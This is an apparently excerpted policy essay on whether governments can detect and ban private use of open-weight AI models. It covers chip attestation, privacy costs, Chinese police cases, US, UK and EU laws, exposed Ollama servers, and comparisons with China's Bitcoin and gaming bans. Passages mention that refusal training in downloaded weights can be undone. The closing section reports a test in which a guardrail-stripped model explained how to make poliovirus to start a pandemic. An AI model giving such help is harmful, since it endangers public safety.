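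Nvidia already sells data-centre chips that can attest to the software they are running, and customers use this to make sure that a cloud company has not interfered with their work. Turning this into a system that reports customers to a regulator would require a new verifier, a list of registered models and a rule that cloud companies must refuse chips that fail the check. FlexHEG is further away, because chipmakers would have to build the secure processor and casing into new products. A Senate proposal would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips to stop diversion, a much simpler task than checking the models they run.

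*The Open Weight Paradox* acknowledges that older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties remain problems. Chips without attestation will stay in use for years. A national scheme would also have to cover chips from every manufacturer, including Chinese ones, or customers could buy chips without the checks. Foreign governments may not trust American chips that transmit information about their owners. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold to China, after American lawmakers proposed tracking features.

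Altering a model changes its fingerprint, so a list of fingerprints also has the same weakness as a download site's block on banned files. A regulator would have to register each of the many versions of Qwen separately or treat honest users of unlisted versions as suspects.

Limiting unattested work avoids the need for the list, but the limit is hard to set. Scientists, film studios and engineers run their own programs on the same chips, and a low limit would force them all to register. A limit high enough to exempt them would probably also allow a model that runs on a few chips. Like the November rule, such a limit would be more effective against training than against inference.

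### The privacy objection

A cloud company could find out exactly what a customer was running by inspecting the customer's machine, but it would also see everything else there, such as a hospital's patient records or a law firm's client documents. Many organisations run open-weight models themselves because they don't want another company to see such material, and routine inspection would remove their main reason for doing so.

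Supporters of attestation have a good answer to the concern about patient records, because a fingerprint reveals much less than an inspection. The verifier learns which model is running, not what the user asks it or what it answers. Chips can also process data in a protected area that the cloud company cannot read, so in principle a hospital could prove that it was using a registered model without showing anyone a patient's file.

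It addresses other concerns less well. A register linking named people to the models they run would still be sensitive, much as a library's lending records are. It would include researchers testing an uncensored version of DeepSeek and journalists using one. The state would decide which models were on the approved list, and could remove one for political reasons as easily as for safety. In China, where companies already train models to avoid some political subjects, a fingerprint check could prevent people from using versions with those limits removed.

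Building remote controls into chips also creates a security risk. If a regulator can slow down every unregistered model in the country, an attacker who steals the regulator's keys may be able to slow down other systems too, including those of hospitals and banks. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring several parties to approve each instruction, though this makes the system slower and more complicated to run.

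Monitoring can also drive people to services and hardware that are harder to monitor. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that severe restrictions without a supervised alternative move activity from partly auditable clouds to private hardware, foreign providers and illegal suppliers. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before the Justice Department broke it up. The smugglers were evading export controls, so the case is weak evidence about what domestic users would do. Most companies would probably agree to identify themselves, as they do when they open a bank account. Dissidents, criminals and others who value secrecy have the strongest reason to leave the cloud, and they could run smaller models on their own machines.

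The paper suggests subsidising access to monitored clouds to keep more users where auditors can see them. This would appeal to universities and small companies that need large models and can't afford the chips. It would appeal less to someone who wants a 30-billion-weight model, which runs on a gaming graphics card. The cards already in people's homes can't report which model they are running, and most will keep working for years.

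## Forbidding people to run a model on their own machines

A state that can't learn of a private copy through a cloud company or a chip can still regulate the copy's owner, by requiring a licence to run a model at home or making it an offence to have one. China does neither. Its filing rules exempt anyone who doesn't offer a service to the public, and no Chinese rule in force seems to require people to notify anyone before running a downloaded model for themselves. Chinese police act on what people publish or do with the output.

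### Chinese police cases from June 2026

On 3 June 2026, police in Shanxi province in northern China publicised five cases involving AI-made content. According to 植德's June 2026 digest, a company employee in Datong made a video about a factory explosion that never happened, in which a worker's whole face was supposedly burned. Another person invented a fire at a stadium. Two others made up fatal road crashes, one by pasting a link to a similar story into an AI writing service and posting the result. The fifth sold goods on a live stream using an AI double of Cheng Li-wun, chair of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, who was visiting the mainland.

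Police gave all five people administrative penalties, which don't require a criminal trial. On 16 June, the Ministry of Public Security publicised a similar case from Guangxi, where someone advertised their business with fake interviews with uniformed police officers.

The police accounts don't name the models, and the outcome would presumably have been the same if all six people had run models on their own computers. If they had kept the videos to themselves, police would have had no complaint to follow up. China's labelling rules similarly require users to declare AI-generated content only when they publish it online.

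This approach suits harms that need an audience. The published video is the evidence, and Chinese platforms have their users' identities on record, so police can usually trace it to a person. This is harder in countries without real-name rules. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites in late September 2026 for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Eight had manipulated images online at the time, and 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to an image generator beside their biography or portrait. Several countries have made such images a crime, but Shultz and colleagues report that the perpetrators are often difficult to identify.

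Policing the output also doesn't help when the user publishes nothing, as with images kept at home or an attack on a company's software that nobody has noticed yet.

### Laws on import, possession and use

Lawmakers elsewhere have gone further than China, though for narrow purposes or without success. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). Starting 180 days after enactment, it would have banned imports of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China. Its definition of technology includes software, so downloading a Chinese model's weights would probably have counted as an import.

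Anyone who wilfully broke the import ban would have faced up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under American export law. The maximum civil penalty would have been at least $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, even for a free download. The bill's better-known fines of up to $100 million applied to organisations that do AI research with Chinese institutions, not to imports.

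The bill would ban neither possession nor use. Someone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights before the deadline could keep running them, and passing a copy to a neighbour would not be an import. But the definition is broad enough to include graphics cards assembled in China, which many people would need to run any model at all. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that the bill would damage American technical strength. In April 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the bill's last action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

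Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to possess, make, adapt or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the weights of a model fine-tuned for this purpose would count even if their owner had never run the model. A general image model published for ordinary uses does not seem to count.

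The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People have a defence if they prove that they did not know or have reason to suspect what the file was, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for long. Police, the security services and the communications regulator Ofcom have defences for their work. A site that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know that a file was such a tool and removes it promptly once it finds out. In late July 2026, the official text still marked the section as not yet in force.

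According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, a new British offence covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. Parliament did not extend the offence to possessing them.

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of tool. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned placing on the EU market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without "significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system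 to generate the material.

The ban on use probably doesn't cover people at home. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the law, defines a "deployer" to exclude anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who runs a nudification model on a classmate's photograph therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although national criminal law may apply. The law is less clear about someone who builds such a tool at home, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

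Publishers of open-weight models face more legal risk, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and answers. A downloaded copy keeps only the first two, and other people can undo the refusal training. A publisher's liability may therefore depend on whether undoing it counts as a significant technical modification. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces draft guidelines on the bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

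| Law | What it targets | Private running at home | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US decoupling bill | Importing AI technology developed in China | Not covered, but a new download probably is | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | In committee since January 2025 |
| British image-generator offence | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made to create child abuse images | Covered if the model was made or adapted for this | Five years in prison | Enacted, but not in force in late July 2026 |
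| EU ban | Supplying or using AI systems to create child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Apparently not covered if purely personal | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

The small companies behind many nudification apps face a lower maximum fine than the EU's headline penalty. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies but the lower for small ones, Jarovsky notes. An app company with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

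The Commission's first enforcement step, on the day the ban began to apply, was to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to also address the misuse of open-weight models, which people can run without going through any of these intermediaries.

### What an authority could observe

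To enforce a general ban on running models privately, officials would need some sign that a particular person was doing it. The easiest sign to collect is a server that accepts requests from outside. The Hacker News (2026) reported that two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, scanned the internet for such servers running Ollama, a program for running models, and found 175,000 in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, more than in any other country. Nearly half of all the servers let the model use other software.

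Many of the machines probably belonged to hobbyists. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found 32% of them on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom and home networks. Machines rented from smaller hosting companies stayed online longest and were more often running a model when scanned. Those on home and telecom networks stored more models on average.

The scan is a poor guide to how many people run models privately. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the same computer, so the scan could find only machines whose owners had opened them to the network, deliberately or by mistake. If 10% of Chinese users had done so, about 530,000 machines in China ran Ollama, and if only 1% had, about 5.3 million did. The actual share is unknown, and many people use other programs. A regulator could still act on the exposed machines. A server that lets anyone on the internet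 use its model might count as a public service under the Interim Measures, though no published case seems to have tested this.

Purchase records are weaker evidence. A shop could report everyone who buys a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but most buyers want it for games or video editing. An order for two servers with eight data-centre chips each would be stronger evidence.

Electricity use also distinguishes large installations from small ones. A powerful consumer graphics card draws around 450 watts at full load, so generating answers continuously for an hour uses about as much electricity as running an electric oven for fifteen minutes. An electricity company could not distinguish that from gaming. Two eight-chip servers running Kimi K3 might draw 20 kilowatts, which would stand out in a flat but not in an office building with its own server room.

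People are a better source of information than meters. Colleagues, flatmates and repair technicians may see a banned model on someone's screen, and an angry former employee may report a company that runs one. Such reports work best against organisations, because many people know about a model that serves 200 staff. Someone who uses a model alone and tells nobody is unlikely to be reported.

Police may also find weights on a device seized for another reason. Model files are large and usually have recognisable names, but encryption can hide them. Britain has strengthened device searches at its border. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller has digital child abuse images can require the traveller to unlock a device, and refusing is an offence. The power applies only at the border and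 requires prior suspicion, so it does not help officials discover unknown users.

In the ordinary case, a person copies a small model from a memory stick, runs it on a laptop without an internet connection and keeps the output private. Nothing about this reaches a company or a network, so officials could discover it only by examining the laptop. They also could not count such users, so they would not know whether a ban was working.

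### The Bitcoin mining ban

China has already banned another use of privately owned computers, Bitcoin mining, in which machines compete to add transactions to the currency's public ledger and earn new coins for the miners who run them. In May 2021, a committee of the State Council called for a crackdown on mining, and provinces closed mines over the following weeks. In September, ten government bodies declared the business illegal.

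The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, estimated each country's share of the world's mining power before and after the ban. It used the internet addresses of miners who connected to cooperating "pools", groups that combine their computing power and share the rewards. Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, an industry data service, which Reuters cited in November 2025.

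| Date | China's share of world mining power | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |

The zero was probably an artefact. Cambridge's researchers thought many miners had carried on in secret behind foreign proxy servers and had later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. A survey the centre published in 2025 can't settle the matter, because it relied on firms' answers and illegal miners have little reason to respond. In the same Reuters report, the analytics company CryptoQuant put China's share at 15% to 20%.

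The ban had a large effect. China's share had already been falling, but it more than halved between April and September 2021, and large mining companies moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. Even so, China's 14% share in October 2025 represented about twice as much computing power as its 46% share in April 2021, because the world's total mining power had grown roughly sevenfold. Newer machines use much less electricity for the same work, which partly explains how miners could expand without attracting more attention.

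Like private use of a model, cryptocurrency mining is done on equipment that people own and can move and hide, but it is much easier to detect. A typical mining machine in 2021 drew more than three kilowatts day and night, was useless for anything else and had to stay in contact with a pool. A laptop running a small model uses far less power, has other uses and can work offline. If a state with as much control over the electricity grid as China could not end mining, it would have even less success in finding small private models.

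Miners, however, earn money for every hour their machines run, so they can profit even after bribing an official or renting a remote warehouse. Most people who run a model at home gain much less, and in China they can use Doubao or Qwen for free. A ban might therefore persuade a larger share of them than of miners to stop, even if officials caught very few.

### Limits on children's gaming

China has also tried to control what children do on their own phones and computers. From November 2019, minors could play online games for at most 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Game companies had to enforce the limits by checking players' names and ages.

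David Zendle and colleagues tested the rule's effect in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2023). They used playing records from more than two billion accounts in China, covering about seven billion hours in the months before and after the rule took effect. They counted an account as a heavy player in any week in which it played for at least four hours a day on six days. After the rule, accounts were 1.14 times more likely to play heavily in a given week. They had decided in advance that an effect this small would not be meaningful, so they concluded that heavy play had not fallen, not that the rule had increased it.

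The study's main weakness is that its records did not include players' ages, so adults' playing time could have hidden a fall among minors, particularly if children were a small share of the accounts. The study also predates the stricter rule of September 2021, which allows minors to play only from 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. That rule seems to have had more effect in the games of Tencent, the largest company, which reported that minors' share of playing time in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% in September 2021. However, Tencent counted only accounts registered to minors, so children who borrow a grandparent's account appear in its figures as adults.

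The gaming limits resemble a ban on private models because both concern what millions of people do at home for their own benefit. But an online game connects to a company that can log and end each session, so the limits were in effect a rule for services, like China's filing system. A downloaded model is more like an offline game, which runs without connecting to the company's servers.

### The case for an imperfect ban

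A ban can be useful even if most people who break it are never caught. MacCarthy, who compared dangerous models with guns, also pointed out that governments outlaw child abuse images although they cannot find every copy. Part of the reasoning is that most people obey the law without being watched. Companies, hospitals and universities would delete a banned model because they have auditors, insurers and staff who might report them. Public guides and easy installers would disappear too, so the remaining users would need more skill and patience.

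A possession offence also lets police act earlier. British law already forbids making and possessing child abuse images. The new offence would let prosecutors charge someone for having a tool to make such images, without proving that the person had used it. A state that feared biological weapons might want the same power over a model fine-tuned on dangerous research.

The most serious practical objection is that violations are hard to detect. Suppose a state fined private users 15,000 yuan, the maximum in China for using an unapproved VPN, and caught one user in a thousand each year. The average user would lose 15 yuan a year, or about $2, which wouldn't deter anyone who made the calculation. Most people don't calculate this way, and a few frightening cases can deter many others, as China's VPN penalties suggest. But the people least affected by fear are often those the ban is meant to stop.

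Gun control is a limited guide to controlling models because models are easy to copy. When Australia tightened its gun laws after a mass shooting in 1996, the government bought back and destroyed about 650,000 firearms, leaving that many fewer in the country. Someone who hands in a hard drive with a model on it may have another copy at home and can make more for free. Guns are also easier to police because they have to be made in a factory or workshop, and firing them makes noise and uses up ammunition.

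Illegal images are a closer comparison, since they are also files that people can copy for free. Police still catch offenders through reports from platforms, undercover work and cooperation between countries, including some between the United States and China, as MacCarthy notes. But these methods mostly find people when they exchange images, and someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't need to exchange anything after getting the first copy.

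Even if detection were perfect, a ban would still face the objection that these models have legitimate uses. Child abuse images have no lawful use for ordinary people, so police don't have to ask why someone has them. But the same general-purpose model can translate a text for a student or help a criminal write a fraudulent email. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council in July 2026, argued that the law should therefore regulate conduct rather than code. Schnapper-Casteras, general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, cited a survey in which nearly half of the start-up founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Schnapper-Casteras also asked how an American ban would treat a company that ran a Chinese model on its own servers, or one whose product was based on an improved version of such a model. Neither question is easy to answer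 when the company has done nothing else wrong.

Supporters of a ban can reply that punishing misuse comes too late for some harms, such as the release of a pathogen. States already require licences for explosives and dangerous microbes for this reason, although both have lawful uses. This is a good argument for licensing models that add substantially to such a danger, but not the general models that most people run.

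The harder a state looks for banned models, the more it intrudes on people's privacy. If one laptop in 200 held a banned model and police inspected laptops at random, they would search 199 innocent people's machines for each offender they found. Those machines also hold messages, medical records and journalists' notes. Officials would probably search selectively, which would spare most people but let the state use the offence against people it already disliked, such as a dissident with a copy of an uncensored model.

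American constitutional law would also limit a possession offence. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone for merely possessing obscene films at home. It made an exception for child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), largely because producing it harms real children. The law on synthetic images is less settled. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a possession charge against a man accused of generating obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Prosecutors appealed, and other charges remained. If the Constitution can protect private possession of such images, a ban on having a general text model at home would be even harder to defend.

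### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with illegal images holds best for models made for one criminal purpose, such as an image model fine-tuned to create child abuse material. Few people have a lawful reason to own one, having the file is good evidence of intent, and a ban takes nothing from anyone else. Police will still miss most copies on private disks, but can act when they find one. Nudification models are similar, though the law has to allow consensual and medical images, as EU law does.

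The comparison with guns works moderately well for the largest general models, because a state can trace the hardware, companies will obey, and few individuals could run such a model at home anyway. But most of the restriction comes from controls on cloud companies and chip sellers, so making it an offence to run a model privately would add little, except against an organisation with its own data centre.

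The comparison is weakest for small general-purpose models, which include most of what people run at home. They are common and useful, and a computer running one looks like any other. A ban would mainly affect law-abiding users and give police an extra charge to bring after they had found another crime.

A small model with a rare and dangerous skill is the hardest case, because the harm could justify a ban even though violations couldn't be detected. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus in a laboratory to start a pandemic, and the model answered. Such instructions may not work, and anyone following them would still need materials and laboratory skill. Laboratories and companies that sell synthetic DNA can watch for people seeking these, but nobody can monitor a model running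 on an offline laptop.
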